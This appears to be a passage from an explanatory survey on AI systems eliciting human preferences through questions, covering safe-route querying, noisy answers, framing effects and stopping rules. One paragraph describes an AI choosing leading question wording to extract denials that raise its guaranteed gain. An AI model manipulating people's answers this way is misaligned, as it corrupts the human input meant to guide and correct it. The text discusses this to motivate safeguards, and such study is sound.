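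In some offices, every route changes something the robot doesn't have permission to change, so the robot has no route it can safely take until someone answers its questions. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a method for this case. The robot asks for permission to make changes until it finds an acceptable route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the owner that it can't do the job safely.

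In one example, two routes share an obstacle that has a 50% chance of being acceptable to cross, and each route has another obstacle of its own that has a 60% chance. Asking first about the obstacle most likely to be acceptable takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about the shared obstacle takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes and ends the search.

The best first question changes when refusals are likely. If the shared obstacle has a 90% chance of being acceptable and the others have a 10% chance each, the robot should ask about the two separate obstacles first. If the owner forbids both, the robot has proved there is no safe route. Asking in this order takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if the robot starts with the shared obstacle.

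On 6-by-6 grids with up to 14 carpets, two shortcuts based on this idea needed only slightly more questions than the best possible method. With 14 carpets, computing the exact best question took about 41 seconds each time, while the shortcuts were much faster. The simulated owners always answered correctly, and the robot knew the probability that each carpet was acceptable.

### When people give wrong answers

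Both of these permission methods treat a single answer as final. Regan and Boutilier's method also eliminates every reward that contradicts an answer, and Regan and Boutilier leave handling mistaken answers to future work. This is risky when there are many questions. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the true objective has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of remaining in the set after 20 questions that bear on it.

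Repeating each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to about 86%, but triples the work. The 86% figure is correct only if the mistakes are independent, but someone who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again. Alternatively, the AI can keep every objective that contradicts no more than three of the 20 answers. The true objective then has about a 98% chance of staying in the set, but many wrong objectives that differ from it on only one or two questions will stay too, so the AI remains more cautious.

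Mindermann and colleagues update the posterior after each answer, which reweights the candidates instead of eliminating them. Suppose the AI asks whether u4 is right and the person answers correctly 95% of the time.

| Answer | Probability of u4 after elimination | Probability of u4 after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0% | 0.16% |
| Yes | 100% | 37% |

After a "no", elimination and reweighting nearly agree. A 99% credible region leaves out u4, although a 99.9% region includes it until the person says no a second time. The methods differ greatly after a "yes". Since u4 started at only 3%, most "yes" answers are mistakes. An AI using elimination would keep only u4 and do nothing from then on, despite a 63% chance that another objective is right. With reweighting, later answers can correct the mistake.

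Reweighting depends on a good estimate of how often people are wrong. As with demonstrations, overestimating people's accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it. Mindermann and colleagues say that underestimating it makes learning inefficient.

### What asking can't settle

The wording of a question can change the answer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one response as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described it as letting 400 people die, only 22% did. An AI that eliminates objectives based on people's answers could rule out opposite objectives depending on which wording it used.

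An AI that chooses its own wording may also have a reason to ask leading questions. Getting someone to deny u4 raises the guaranteed gain from 0 to 1, whether or not the denial is true. If the AI eliminates objectives after a single answer and picks questions by the guaranteed gain it expects afterwards, it will favor a question that nearly everyone answers with "no". Reweighting removes this incentive if the AI correctly models how the wording affects answers, because a "no" that people would give whatever they wanted leaves every probability unchanged. A simpler safeguard is for people to write and test the questions in advance.

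People have no settled answer to some questions. A person may never have thought about how many minutes of delay would justify scratching a floor, and may give a number only because the AI asked for one. Regan and Boutilier let people say they aren't sure, and take this to mean that the reward is close to the value in the question. That can be wrong, because someone may also be unsure about a reward that is much higher or lower than that. It is safer for the AI to treat the answer as giving little information and keep the range as it was.

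If the objectives belong to different people, questions can show how much person 4 would lose, or whether person 4 would accept compensation, but they can't remove the disagreement between the people.

An AI that assumes everyone shares one objective may mistake disagreement for error. Suppose it asks 100 people whether a plan would harm them, and three say yes. If it expects 5% of answers to be wrong, it will ignore the three objections, because it would expect about five from mistakes alone. Asking everyone again would help. If mistakes are independent, the chance that a particular person wrongly objects twice is 0.25%, so three people who object both times are probably not all mistaken.

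### When to stop asking

A question is worth asking if the expected improvement outweighs the time and annoyance of answering it. Bıyık and colleagues recommend stopping when no available question would provide enough information to justify that burden. But looking only one question ahead can make the AI stop too soon. Suppose that in the four-objective example we subtract 3 points per question for time and annoyance. Asking about u4 adds 2.42 points on average, and asking about u3 by itself adds 0.12, so neither seems worthwhile. Asking about both is worthwhile, because it adds 7.12 points and we subtract at most 6.

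The methods use different tests for when the AI knows enough.

| Method | The AI stops when |
|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier | the largest possible regret is small enough |
| Brown and colleagues | the regret at the 95% level is below a limit in every starting state |
| Lindner and colleagues | a bound on the error from using the estimated set is small enough |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | it has found a safe policy or proved that none exists |

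A maximum-regret limit gives the strongest assurance, but the AI may ask many of its questions only to prove that a policy it has already found is good. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the AI had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions but needed more to prove it. People may find it hard to choose a limit in raw reward, so Brown and colleagues suggest using a percentage, such as a loss of no more than 5% of the best possible score.

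For an AI that uses maximin, the equivalent test is whether any answer could still raise the guaranteed gain by a worthwhile amount. Once only u1 and u2 remain, no answer could change the AI's policy, so it should stop asking even though it is still uncertain.

Low uncertainty is a poor reason to stop asking questions if the set may not contain the right objective. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' tests, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the AI considered only rewards that added up the features separately. The answers to its questions made it confident, but it behaved badly in new environments. When it also considered rewards that depended on combinations, it did well, even though its questions were still about the simpler rewards.

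A designer can check for this by holding back some questions, predicting the answers from the remaining objectives, and then asking them. If people give wrong answers 5% of the time and the set is right, there is only about a 1% chance that three or more of ten answers will contradict a correct prediction. Three contradictions would therefore be a good reason to add objectives to the set, even if the AI then has to do less until people answer more questions.
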